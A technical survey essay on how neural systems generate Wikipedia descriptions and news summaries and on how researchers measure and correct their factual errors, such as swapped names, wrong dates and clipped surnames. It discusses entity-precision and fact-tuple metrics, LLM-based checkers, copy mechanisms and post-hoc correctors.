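| Gargoyle, software for wireless routers | embedded operating system | Linux distribution |

None of these is clearly false. An office that collects statistics is a statistical service in the ordinary sense, and a Linux distribution for routers is an embedded operating system, one built into a device. "Geographical feature" is too vague to be useful, but it isn't untrue. Ta and colleagues point out that the last two descriptions share no words with their paragraphs. This shows that the generator didn't take its words from the source, but it doesn't make the descriptions wrong.

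The list contains no wrong place or surname, but one of the samples shown to the students misspells a first name. The source paragraph mentions Nicholas Salvador, and the generated description spells his first name "Nicolas". A network that copied the token would have kept the "h", so either the network did not copy it or the error arose when someone typed up the table.

Ta and colleagues suggest pointer-generator networks, among other methods, as a remedy for repetition and factual errors, but they didn't test one. The suggestion is reasonable for repetition, because See and colleagues nearly eliminated it in news summaries by penalising repeated attention, and Venzin and colleagues roughly halved the number of repeated noun phrases in early German tests.

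The German summaries give less reason to hope that copying prevents wrong categories. "Prussian general" is the same kind of error as the disputed descriptions, but more clearly false, and a pointer-generator produced it even though the right word was in its input.

Bhowmik and de Melo tested copying, though from lists of facts. A version of their network that could only copy had a BLEU score of 10.9 on the more varied of their two datasets, compared with 51.9 for the full network. A description needs words such as "by" and "in", which the facts don't supply, so a network has to generate words as well as copy them.

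In one of their examples, a place name also differs from the reference without being wrong. The reference reads "street in boelenslaan", and the copying network produced "street in achtkarspelen". Achtkarspelen is the Dutch municipality that contains the village of Boelenslaan. An automatic comparison of names would count both this and Gelsenkirchen as errors.

### A father with his son's birthday

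The first paragraph of a Wikipedia article is almost entirely about the article's subject. In *DESCGEN*, Shi, Joshi and Zettlemoyer (2021) studied a harder case, where the sources are web pages and news stories that merely mention the subject. Each subject has nine documents on average, which total more than 11,000 words for subjects from Wikipedia. One network picks out relevant sentences, and a second writes a description from them.

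Two people rated 100 descriptions from each of three generators on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Generator | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| T5, large version | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| T5, smaller version | 4.6 | 2.6 |

Shi and colleagues observed that the generators mostly reused words from the documents, so too little copying didn't cause the low faithfulness ratings. In most of the unfaithful descriptions, the generator had either copied words unrelated to the subject or combined information into a statement that the documents didn't support.

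The main example is the economist Carl Menger. One source document states that Karl Menger was born in Vienna on 13 January 1902, and its next sentence identifies his father as the economist Carl Menger (1840–1921). The smaller T5 gave Carl Menger his son's date and place of birth, and another generator, MARGE, also gave him his son's birth date.

Copying can't prevent this kind of swap. The two first names differ by one letter, and the sentence that mentions the father is mostly about his relation to the son.

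The large T5 avoided the error by writing only "Carl Menger was an Austrian economist." BART correctly added that he was one of the founders of marginal utility theory. Both left out his dates, so a fair comparison of accuracy would also have to count the facts each generator included.

Shi and colleagues also tested how much the generators relied on what they had already learned. The generators scored between 16 and 17 on ROUGE-L when given only the name of a subject from Wikipedia, and between 24 and 29 with the documents. The documents helped considerably, but the generators had difficulty working out which statements in them were about the right person.

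### Dates in the Wikipedia app

The most thorough trial of generated descriptions took place on Wikipedia. *Descartes* (Šakota, Peyrard and West, 2022) presents a system of the same name that writes short descriptions in 25 languages. The system is based on a multilingual version of BART and can use an article's first paragraphs in several languages, existing descriptions in other languages and the subject's Wikidata category. At the time, short descriptions were missing from 10 per cent of Dutch articles and nearly all Kazakh articles.

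*Descartes* includes an error analysis of 300 articles, in which the generated descriptions contained more factual errors than those by human editors. Most of the errors were wrong years or a missing "former". Leaving out "former" is an error of omission, like cutting Dahl's surname. The analysis doesn't count wrong places or damaged surnames separately, and neither do Shi and colleagues or Ta and colleagues.

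In one printed example, versions of the system with fewer inputs described a judoka from Suriname as Dutch. Another description calls a Gulf football cup a golf tournament. German and Dutch use the same word for "gulf" and "golf", which may explain the error.

*Descartes* tests copying only with a simple baseline that uses the article's opening words as the description. The researchers scored this baseline on similarity to human descriptions, not accuracy. The copied words amount to a title and a verb, which make a poor description but are unlikely to be false, so the test can't show whether copying would have avoided the wrong years.

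*Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (Šakota, Brant and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the system. For a month and a half, the app offered 375 editors two suggestions each for the articles they were working on, 3,968 in all. The editors could accept a suggestion, change it or write their own description. Volunteers then graded the results in 12 languages on a scale from 1 to 5.

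The accepted suggestions averaged 4.1 and the human descriptions 4.2. The graders would have reverted 2.3 per cent of the accepted suggestions, compared with 15 per cent of the descriptions by editors who saw no suggestions. But they would have rewritten about a quarter of each.

These figures reflect both the system and the editors' choices, because nobody graded the suggestions that editors rejected. The editors' judgement evidently mattered, since suggestions accepted by people with more than 50 edits averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for those accepted by less experienced people. Experienced editors in this trial seem to have been more selective than the editors Kaffee and colleagues interviewed, who reused generated sentences without checking them.

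The grades also cover general quality, so a vague description and a false one could both get a 2. The closest thing to a count of factual errors is the list of complaints editors sent through the app. Of these, 43 per cent were about "not enough info", 21 per cent about inappropriate suggestions and 14 per cent about incorrect dates. The percentages match a total of 14 complaints, which would mean only two were about dates. Few editors used the function, so the complaints are weak evidence of how common wrong dates were.

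Šakota and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the app show a description with a date only if the article's text supports that date. Wrong years had stood out in the earlier error analysis, and a program can easily check whether a year occurs in a text. They also recommend leaving out biographies of living people, at the request of the app's developers, although their tests hadn't revealed a particular problem with those articles.

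The date rule works after the generator has finished and doesn't require it to copy anything. How many errors it prevents depends on what counts as support. If the program only checks whether the year appears in the article, it will block a birth year that the article never mentions but let through "Norwegian botanist born in 1974", because Dahl's article gives 1974 as the year of her death.

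## Counting wrong facts in generated Wikipedia introductions

To find a swapped name or date, a program has to compare whole statements. *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text* (Goodrich, Rao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure that does this for generated Wikipedia introductions. It can detect a wrong birthplace for Dahl, but not an invented detail such as her studies in Paris. A simpler measure from 2021 does the opposite. Newer checkers based on language models are designed to catch both kinds of error, but they miss many and flag many correct statements as wrong.

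### Introductions written from web pages

Goodrich and colleagues tested their measure on the output of a system built by Liu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the measure. The system's dataset covers about 2.3 million English Wikipedia articles. The median article cites two documents, the median length of the cited text is about 2,300 words, and web searches typically add about 49,000 more. The median introduction is 78 words long. Liu and colleagues removed the Wikipedia article itself and close copies of it from the search results because they contain the text the system is supposed to write. Only about 59 per cent of the words in the real introductions also occur in the sources, compared with 76 per cent for CNN/*Daily Mail*, so a system that only copied couldn't reproduce them.

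The system ranks the source paragraphs by how often they contain the words of the article's title, with more weight on rare words:

paragraph score = sum over the title's words of (times the word occurs in the paragraph) × log(all paragraphs ÷ paragraphs containing the word)

Suppose that "Dahl" occurs in 100 of 1,000 paragraphs, and "Ingrid" and "Moe" in 20 each. With natural logarithms, a paragraph that gives her full name once, along with her birthplace, Bergen, scores 10.1. A paragraph that mentions "Dahl" six times scores 13.8, even if it is about her brother. The network receives only the highest-ranked text, at most 11,000 tokens, so the paragraph that mentions Bergen could be left out.

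The network has no separate copy mechanism. Its best version scored 38.8 on ROUGE-L, compared with 12.7 for an older kind of network with attention. The choice of paragraphs mattered at least as much. When the researchers ranked paragraphs by the word pairs they shared with the real introduction, which a working system couldn't do, one network's score rose from 34.2 to 59.3.

Raters gave the best version between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5 for grammar, focus and three other linguistic qualities, but nobody rated factual accuracy. Some of the printed examples contain factual errors. One places the airport of Errachidia, in Morocco, "in the province of rabat", although Errachidia is the capital of its own province, across the Atlas mountains from Rabat.

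Liu and colleagues also trained networks to write whole articles. Given only the title "Wings Over Kansas", one network described it as an album in one attempt, a 1965 show in another and a film in a third. Another network, which also had source documents, correctly described it as an aviation website, but called it "the best aviation history website i have encountered". It had probably copied a reader's praise, which the source may well support but which doesn't belong in an encyclopedia.

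### Comparing facts with the real introduction

Goodrich and colleagues reduce each statement to a fact tuple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dahl, place of birth, Bergen). They trained several networks to extract these tuples, taking the correct answers from Wikidata. One kind classifies the relation between two names in a sentence and was trained on 2.9 million positive and 34 million negative examples. Another kind, which they call end-to-end, outputs all the tuples in a text and was trained on 2.5 million examples.

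Wikidata is an imperfect answer key. If it gives Bergen as Dahl's birthplace, "Dahl visited Bergen" can end up in the training data as a statement of where she was born. Wikidata also lacks many facts that articles contain. One article calls Christopher Simon "an Australian actor and producer", and the end-to-end network correctly extracted "actor" as his occupation, but this counted as an error because his target list had no occupation.

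Two evaluators reviewed such supposed errors from 30 articles and found that 77.8 per cent of the end-to-end network's were true facts. The best end-to-end network had a measured precision of 72 per cent. If the reviewed errors are typical, its real precision was much higher:

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.778 ≈ 0.94

To score a generated introduction, the program extracts tuples from it and from the real Wikipedia introduction, which serves as the reference summary. The program doesn't look at the source documents. Let G be the set of tuples from the generated text and R the set from the reference:

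fact accuracy = (number of tuples in both G and R) ÷ (number of tuples in G whose subject and relation occur together in a tuple in R)

The denominator includes only generated tuples that share both subject and relation with a tuple in the reference. If the reference gives Dahl's birthplace but doesn't mention her education, any birthplace in the generated text counts, whether right or wrong, but claims about her education don't. This avoids penalising true facts that Wikipedia's editors left out, but it also means that invented details aren't counted as errors when the reference has no matching tuple.

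The measure can also count a correct fact as an error when a relation has several correct answers. If the reference calls Simon an actor and the generated text calls him a producer, the tuples disagree, even if he is both.

The extractor's reliability also varies by relation. The end-to-end network found 98 per cent of the birth dates in the answer key, 73 per cent of the birthplaces and 58 per cent of the occupations. The program has to find a fact in both texts before it can compare them. If its chances of finding a birthplace in each text were independent, it would find only about half of all birthplaces in both (0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.53), though the neglected facts in the answer key make this estimate rough.

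### Agreement with human ratings

Four evaluators rated the factual accuracy of 30 generated introductions about actors and 30 from all of Wikipedia. The figures are Spearman correlations with their ratings, where 1 means that the measure ranks the introductions in the same order as the evaluators and 0 means no relation:

| Measure | Actors | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.583 | 0.384 |
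| ROUGE-2 | 0.639 | 0.435 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.634 | 0.339 |
| Tuples from OpenIE | 0.258 | 0.128 |
| Tuples from the relation classifier | 0.523 | 0.250 |
| Tuples from the end-to-end network | 0.645 | 0.314 |
| The same, skipping sentences without names | 0.668 | 0.453 |

OpenIE, an older extraction method, takes its relations from the wording of the sentence. It produced tuples such as (Abdel, is in, Ultimate Force) from the article about Simon, and these are of little use in a comparison.

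Only the last version beat ROUGE-2 on both samples, and its lead was small. With 30 introductions, a correlation of 0.453 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the lead of 0.018 could easily be due to chance. The rating rules may also have raised ROUGE's correlation with the ratings. Evaluators had to give the lowest score to any introduction without a claim they could check against the reference, and such an introduction probably shares few words with the reference, so ROUGE would score it low too.

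The evaluators, like the measure, had to ignore claims that the reference neither supported nor refuted. The correlations therefore can't show how well the measure handles invented details of this kind.

### Names that the source doesn't contain

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, proposed a measure that needs no relations and no reference summary. A standard program picks out the named entities in the generated summary, and another step looks for each of them in the source:

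entity precision = (named entities in the summary that also occur in the source) ÷ (all named entities in the summary)

One example summary states that people in Italy and the Netherlands drink less coffee than people in the UK. The source mentions Italy and the Netherlands but not the UK, so entity precision is 2/3.

Nan and colleagues used the measure on three news datasets and on summaries by BART, the pretrained network that made few errors in the news studies. They suspected that the reference summaries were teaching BART to add names. To test this, they removed every reference sentence containing a name that the source lacked, then trained BART again. All figures are percentages:

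| Dataset | Reference summaries | BART, original training data | BART, filtered training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 90.5 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | 96.6 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| XSum | 79.3 | 93.6 | 98.2 |

On XSum, filtering the training data cut the share of unsupported names from 6.4 to 1.8 per cent without any change to the network. It removed a third of the training examples but lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.2 points. BART did not improve simply by avoiding names, since it still recovered 79.6 per cent of the names in the references, compared with 80.3 per cent before. Training BART to list the important names before writing the summary raised the share of supported names further, to 99.0 per cent, but reduced ROUGE-1 by two points.

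Nan and colleagues tested BART only on articles whose reference summaries had passed the filter, which excluded the hardest third, and their measure ignores dates, numbers and everything else that isn't a name. These limits may help explain why even 93.6 per cent looks surprisingly good for XSum. With two names per summary, the average in the references, that score would mean an unsupported name in only about one summary in eight, whereas Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in about two thirds of the summaries written by neural networks.

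### Oslo and Paris under both measures

A generated summary might read "Ingrid Moe Dahl, born in Oslo, studied in Paris". Of its three named entities, Dahl and Oslo occur in the source and Paris doesn't, so entity precision is 2/3. The measure counts Paris as an error but misses the wrong birthplace, because the source mentions Oslo as the place where she died.

Fact accuracy treats the two errors the other way round. The reference has a tuple for Dahl's birthplace, so (Dahl, place of birth, Oslo) goes into the denominator, and it fails to match Bergen. The reference has no tuple about her education, so the program drops Paris from the calculation. The score is 0/1, or zero, and all of that is due to Oslo. Separating the errors makes the difference clearer:

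| Generated summary | Entity precision | Fact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Bergen | 2/2 | 1/1 |
| Born in Oslo | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| Born in Bergen, studied in Paris | 2/3 | 1/1 |
| Born in Oslo, studied in Paris | 2/3 | 0/1 |

A system that copies names perfectly but mixes up their roles would still have perfect entity precision, so such scores are limited evidence that copying makes summaries more accurate. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022), for example, reports an average gain of 2.28 in entity-level consistency, but this is weak evidence that the summaries give the names the right roles.

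Nan and colleagues explicitly left wrong relations to future work. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) describes a later measure that extracts tuples from the summary and from the source rather than the reference. Each tuple has seven slots, including time and location, so the program can compare when and where something happened as well as who did it.

### Clipped surnames and nicknames

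Both measures also depend on how the program decides that two names are the same. Nan and colleagues accept a name if any word or run of words in it occurs in the source, apart from words such as "the". This is meant to allow for short forms, such as "Obama" and "Barack Obama". The table compares their rule with a stricter one that looks for the entire name as a continuous string:

| Name in the summary | Name in the source | Any part matches | Entire name matches |
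|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid Moe | Ingrid Moe Dahl | yes | yes |
| Ingrid Dahl | Ingrid Moe Dahl | yes | no |
| Ingrid Moe Dahl Hansen | Ingrid Moe Dahl | yes | no |
| Zac Goldwin | Zac Goldsmith | yes | no |
| Robert Cortner | Bob Cortner | yes | no |
| Bob | Robert Cortner | no | no |

The lenient rule accepts three damaged names, including "Zac Goldwin", an error from a real system. The strict rule rejects two of them but also rejects "Ingrid Dahl", a reasonable way to refer to her. Neither rule detects the missing surname in "Ingrid Moe". The lenient rule accepts a nickname only if another part of the name matches, so "Bob" on its own is counted as an invented person.

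Nan and colleagues checked their matching by hand on ten reference summaries and found no mistakes. But journalists seldom combine half of one surname with half of another, so this check was unlikely to reveal the matching's weakness with such names.

A shortened name can hide other errors from the tuple measure. If the program requires subjects to match exactly, as Goodrich and colleagues did when testing their extractor, it finds no match in the reference for (Ingrid Moe, place of birth, Oslo). It then leaves the tuple out, so the wrong birthplace doesn't lower the score. A list of alternative names would help, but it would have to keep Carl Menger separate from his son Karl.

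### How many errors current checkers find

Since about 2019, researchers have also trained networks to judge directly whether a source supports a summary. Early versions were poor at detecting errors about who did what. *FACTKB* (Feng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an elephant at Rabat Zoo threw a stone that hit a girl, and existing checkers did not detect that the summary had the wrong victim. Extra training on facts from a knowledge base improved detection of such errors in news, but balanced accuracy was only about 59 to 65 per cent on two of the three scientific datasets tested.

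Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported statements that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it catches. Guessing scores 50 per cent. On *FaithBench* (2024), a set of summaries chosen because checkers disagreed about them, most checkers did little better than guessing, and GPT-4o scored 56 per cent. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 77.5 per cent on FaithBench for Llama 3.3 with a new prompting method.

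The best published checkers now score about 79.5 per cent on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 statements from 11 datasets, according to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson sell one of the two leading systems, which combines the answers of three commercial models, but they have published its verdicts so that others can check the score.

One of the 11 datasets pairs 358 Wikipedia statements with source text. The best systems score 87.1 per cent on it. Hobbs and Hinson's own system scores 81.9 per cent, partly because it rejects fair paraphrases and statements with a trivial missing detail.

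CNN summaries are harder to check. Those with errors usually have one wrong detail among several correct ones. On their own, two of the three models caught only 37 and 33 per cent of the unsupported summaries, while the combined system caught 58 per cent (33 of 57). Most of the errors that the combined system caught but the better of those two models missed were swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or a writer not named in the article. Checking one sentence at a time helped to expose them.

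The system also has a rule that compares the numbers in a statement with those in the source, much like the date check recommended for the Wikipedia app. It caught 29 unsupported statements but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. This is partly because the data contain far more supported statements, but an editor would still have to deal with the false alarms.

False alarms also distort counts of wrong facts. Averaged over the 11 datasets, one of the models accepts 89.1 per cent of supported statements and catches 66.6 per cent of unsupported ones. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 statements about botanists and 50 are wrong:

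| Statements | Number | Flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 33 |
| Correct | 950 | 104 |
| Total | 1,000 | 137 |

The checker would report an error rate of 13.7 per cent instead of 5, and three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. If another generator made twice as many errors, 100 in all, the reported rate would rise only to 16.5 per cent.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found that checkers with nearly the same overall score can make opposite mistakes. They tested GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, and five decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On answers and summaries that came with a source text, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's Decider both scored about 82.7 per cent. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9 per cent of the faulty texts but rejected 28.8 per cent of those without faults,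 while Decider missed 31.5 per cent and wrongly rejected only 3.2 per cent. GPT-6 Sol would therefore suit an editor who wants to catch every swapped birthplace, while Decider would waste less of the editor's time on false alarms.

Flawed labels in the test data make these scores less reliable. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that at least 9.1 per cent of the examples it examined were ambiguous and 6.6 per cent were mislabelled. A one-point gap between two checkers' scores may therefore mean very little.

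### Wrong names and wrong relations

Researchers disagree about whether wrong names, or entity errors, are harder to detect than other errors. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), entity errors were the easiest for models to detect in every language tested, followed by relation errors and then errors affecting whole sentences. But *FRED* (2025) reports that when the small model GPT-4.1 mini flagged an entity error, it was right 22.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.8 per cent for relation errors.

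Some of this disagreement comes from the boundary between the categories, which *FRED* calls ambiguous. "Born in Oslo" contains the wrong entity if we ask where Dahl was born, and the wrong relation if we ask how she was connected to Oslo. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) points out that a detector of false names misses errors where both names are real and only their relation is wrong. *HalluEntity* (2025) partly solves this by labelling each entity in ChatGPT biographies according to whether the fact containing it is true. Under that scheme, Oslo would be labelled correct in the sentence about Dahl's death and wrong in the one about her birth.

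Liu, Xue and colleagues also compared the models' scores on wrong entities and relations with their scores on fabricated facts. On one dataset, all six models scored 12 to 18 points lower on wrong entities and relations, but on another there was no consistent gap. The models had no source and had to rely on world knowledge, so the result doesn't show how well they would check an introduction against its article.

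### When a judge prefers its own knowledge

A language model given a reference can still rely on its own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that grade answers to factual questions. The models had to compare each answer with a reference answer, but the researchers had replaced some reference answers with a different entity of the same type. An answer that matched the altered reference should have been marked correct, even though it was false.

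With the original references, GPT-4o graded 98.5 per cent of the science answers correctly. With randomly altered references, it graded 49.8 per cent correctly, no better than guessing, because half of the answers should have passed. The models often rejected answers that agreed with the reference. Detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four sets of questions.

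The failures were worse when the altered reference named a famous person, and they almost disappeared when the reference matched the model's prior knowledge. An older judge might therefore reject a summary that faithfully repeats an article's wrong founding date for Google. It would probably follow the source more closely for an article about a minor botanist, because it has little prior knowledge that could conflict with it.

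## Copying whole names and replacing wrong ones

A generator that copies "Ingrid Moe Dahl" as a single unit can't drop the surname. Alternatively, a second program can check the finished summary and replace any name that looks wrong. Researchers tried both approaches between 2020 and 2022, mostly on news. Copying whole names raised the share of names that appear in the source by about two percentage points. The correctors fixed between 7 and 18 of 62 faulty summaries, but each also introduced errors into a few correct ones.

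### A list of names beside the vocabulary

*Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, by Wen Xiao and Giuseppe Carenini, introduces SpanCopy. This method adds whole-name copying to PEGASUS, a pretrained summariser that otherwise writes everything from its vocabulary. A standard name-recognition program first marks every named entity in the source. Each marked stretch of text, called a span, gets a vector that is the average of the encoder's vectors for its tokens.

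At each step, the model gives every span a raw score for how well it fits the sentence so far, and does the same for every vocabulary word. A gate g, a number between 0 and 1, then scales the scores:

scaled score of a span = g × raw score

scaled score of a vocabulary word = (1 − g) × raw score

Each score's weight is e raised to the power of that score, and the weights determine the probabilities, as in the 2016 biography system. If a span has the highest probability, the whole name goes into the summary in one step.

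Suppose the model has written "Ingrid Moe Dahl was born in", the gate is 0.8, and only three candidates matter:

| Next item | Raw score | Scaled score | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo (copied) | 5.5 | 4.4 | 81.5 | 0.57 |
| Bergen (copied) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.38 |
| Norway (written) | 10.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.05 |

The model copies Oslo because, as with single-token copying, nothing in the formula checks the role of the name.

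Clipped names should be rarer, but SpanCopy can still produce "Ingrid Moe" if the name-recognition program marks only those two words, or if the model writes the name from its vocabulary instead of copying it. The gate never rules out writing from the vocabulary, because even when g is 1, each of the tens of thousands of vocabulary words keeps a scaled score of 0 and therefore a weight of 1.

When SpanCopy picks the wrong person, it copies that person's full name correctly, so a reader may not notice the error. In a summary about the economist Carl Menger, for example, it could insert the name of his son, Karl Menger.

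An optional relevance component estimates the probability that each span appears anywhere in the summary and multiplies the span's score by it. Xiao and Carenini added it because only around 10 per cent of the entities in a CNN/*Daily Mail* article belong in the summary. The component could screen out the town where Dahl's sister was born, but it can't choose between Bergen and Oslo because the reference summary contains both.

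### Two points more on average

Xiao and Carenini tested SpanCopy on the two news datasets and on scientific papers from PubMed and arXiv. They measured entity precision and ROUGE:

| Dataset | Precision: references | Precision: PEGASUS | Precision: SpanCopy | Precision: with relevance | ROUGE-1: PEGASUS | ROUGE-1: SpanCopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | 80.4 | 89.9 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 44.6 | 44.2 |
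| XSum | 39.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| PubMed | 70.9 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 46.1 | 46.2 |
| arXiv | 39.1 | 52.7 | 56.9 | 54.2 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

Precision rises by an average of 2.2 points, slightly less than the 2.28 given in the paper's text, and ROUGE scores barely change. With the relevance component, the average gain in precision falls to 1.1 points. On CNN/*Daily Mail*, SpanCopy included 43.2 per cent of the names in the reference summaries, compared with 46.9 per cent for PEGASUS, so some of its higher precision may come from leaving names out.

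The gain on XSum is only 0.7 points, but it rose to 7.0 when Xiao and Carenini trained and tested on articles whose reference summaries contain no names from outside the source. The training labels probably explain this. When a reference names someone the source doesn't mention, the only correct move in training is to write that name from the vocabulary. About 60 per cent of the entities in XSum's references are of this kind, so the model gets a great deal of practice in not copying. (Nan and colleagues put the share at only a fifth, but they matched names more loosely and ignored dates.)

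Nobody rated the summaries for accuracy in either the original paper or the version published in 2023, which warns that they still contain false information. The printed examples show that copying whole names can keep unsupported names out of a summary but doesn't ensure that the copied names are used correctly. One BBC article is about a statue of a Royal Marine in Portsmouth. PEGASUS placed the statue in Hampshire, the county that contains Portsmouth, which is true but isn't in the article. SpanCopy wrote "Portsmouth". The version of SpanCopy with relevance copied the memorial's full name but used it as if it were a battle, describing the marine as marching across the Falklands "during the Falklands War Memorial".

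In another example, PEGASUS's summary of a story about Americans stranded in Yemen named the CNN correspondent Ivan Watson, whom the story never mentions. SpanCopy's summary left him out. Xiao and Carenini suspect that he had appeared in similar stories in the training data.

Later work has addressed misplaced names more directly. In *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Shen, Xuan and Liang (2023) report that their methods considerably reduced such errors in a human evaluation.

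### Training a corrector on deliberate mistakes

Training a corrector requires pairs of faulty and correct summaries, and few such pairs exist. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, made their own by adding errors to reference summaries from CNN/*Daily Mail*. They replaced a name, number or date with another of the same type from the article, or swapped one pronoun for another. In one example, they changed the number of people who fell ill on a cruise ship from 100 to 95, the article's figure for passengers alone.

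They damaged 30 per cent of about 287,000 summaries and left the rest alone so that the corrector would also learn when to change nothing. The corrector, a version of BART, takes the summary and the article as input and rewrites the whole summary, so it can change any word and isn't restricted to names from the source.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, restricted the changes much more tightly. Their system, RFEC, works in three steps:

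1. For each sentence of the summary, it retrieves the two article sentences that share the most wording with it.
2. It gives every name in the summary an error score between 0 and 1.
3. For each name that scores above 0.5, it scores all the names in the retrieved sentences as replacements and inserts the best one, provided that this also scores above 0.5.

RFEC replaces whole names and leaves the other words unchanged. It processes about 4,000 summaries a minute, compared with about 900 for a BART corrector.

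*Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes SpanFact, a system that blanks out the names in a summary and refills each gap with a passage from the source. It treats each gap as a question and predicts where in the source the answer starts and ends. One version blanks out a single name at a time, and the other blanks out all of them and refills them from left to right. Because SpanFact predicts where the passage ends, it could mistakenly stop after "Ingrid Moe". RFEC could do so only if the name-recognition program had made the same mistake.

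### Fixed and spoiled summaries

All three teams used the same collection of about 500 generated news summaries, 62 of which were faulty, and each team judged its own corrections by hand. The last column is calculated from their figures, as explained below.

| Corrector | Faulty summaries fixed | Correct summaries spoiled | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 11 of 62 | 5 of 441 | 6.0% |
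| SpanFact, one name at a time | 18 of 62 | 3 of 446 | 2.3% |
| SpanFact, all names together | 16 of 62 | 4 of 446 | 3.4% |
| RFEC | 7 of 62 | 2 of 441 | 3.9% |

SpanFact has the best record, but Dong and colleagues didn't count some of the damage it did. In a footnote, they exclude cases where the system cut a person's full name to the surname, or broke a sentence because the name-recognition program had made an error. Shortening a name is often harmless in news but would be a fault in the opening sentence of a biography, and they don't say how often it happened.

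A corrector helps only if it fixes more summaries than it spoils, which depends on how many were faulty to begin with. The two effects cancel out when the share of faulty summaries is

spoiling rate ÷ (fixing rate + spoiling rate)

For the corrector by Cao and colleagues, this threshold is 0.011 ÷ (0.177 + 0.011), or about 6 per cent. If it kept the same rates with a generator that made errors in 3 per cent of its summaries, it would spoil more summaries than it corrected. These thresholds are rough because each rests on two to five spoiled summaries, but they suggest that such correctors lose their value as generators improve.

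Cao and Wang tried the BART corrector on summaries from stronger generators, with a similar result. It hardly changed the scores that automatic fact checkers gave BART's summaries. It lowered one checker's score for PEGASUS's CNN/*Daily Mail* summaries from 44.4 to 33.0.

The correctors did far better on artificial errors than on real ones. Cao and colleagues' corrector restored 62 per cent of their artificially damaged summaries word for word, but fixed 18 per cent of the real errors. They conclude that their artificial errors don't represent the variety of real ones. RFEC handled 91 per cent of its artificial test set correctly, but Lee and colleagues call those errors relatively trivial. They created the errors by inserting names from anywhere in the dataset, and a name that the article never mentions is much easier to spot than one in the wrong role.

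Retrieving evidence seemed to reduce the number of summaries that correction spoiled. When Lee and colleagues gave a BART corrector the whole article, it fixed nine summaries and spoiled seven. With only the retrieved sentences, it fixed eight and spoiled two.

### Braham, Raymond and Gallagher

Copying alone can't provide some of the corrections. One article quotes Valerie Braham, whose husband, Philippe, was one of 17 people killed in attacks in Paris. A generated summary listed her among the dead. Both the BART corrector and RFEC changed the name to Philippe Braham, although the two share a surname and both appear in the article. RFEC's next choices were Dan Uzan, who died in a later attack in Copenhagen, and "bat mitzvah", which the name-recognition program had mistaken for a name.

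The BART corrector also fixed a summary that described Steve Woolfenden as a three-year-old injured in a bombing, replacing his name with that of his son, Leo.

RFEC can't correct an error when the right answer isn't a name. One summary about an actor's death said "Raymond", from the title of his sitcom, instead of "the front porch". RFEC gave "Raymond" a high error score, but "the front porch" wasn't on its list of names and no other candidate scored above 0.5, so the error stayed. The same would happen if a summary called Dahl a zoologist, because "botanist" isn't a named entity.

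The BART corrector sometimes changed a name when the error was somewhere else. In one article, a novelist called Gallagher accuses two film-makers of stealing his idea, pointing to the similar premises of the two works. The summary said that he based his accusation on their "names and personalities". The corrector expanded "Gallagher" to "Peter Gallagher" but left the error in place. Such edits could look like an improvement to someone checking only the names.

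RFEC made other sentences worse. Sebastian Vettel had won the Malaysian Grand Prix, but RFEC changed the winner to Nico Rosberg, another racing driver in the article. In a sentence about executions with nitrogen gas, it changed "Nitrogen causes a quick loss of consciousness" to "Netherlands causes a quick loss of consciousness". The name-recognition program had presumably marked "Nitrogen" as a name, since RFEC would not otherwise have changed it.

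### Learning from swapped names without copying

Deliberately swapped names can also be used to train the generator itself, so no second program is needed. In CLIFF, Cao and Wang trained BART and PEGASUS with correct and incorrect summaries of the same article. The correct ones were the reference and a version of it translated into German and back. They made the incorrect ones by replacing a name in the reference with another of the same type from the article.

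The generator represents each summary as a vector, and training adds a penalty based on how similar these vectors are:

penalty = −log( exp(similarity of the two correct summaries) ÷ sum of exp(similarity of one correct summary to each of the others) )

Suppose there are two correct summaries and one incorrect one. The correct summaries have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the incorrect one has a similarity of 0.8 to the first correct one. The penalty is then 0.64. If training lowers the 0.8 to 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.40. The generator therefore learns to represent "born in Bergen" and "born in Oslo" differently, even though the sentences are nearly identical, but it gains no new way to copy either town's name.

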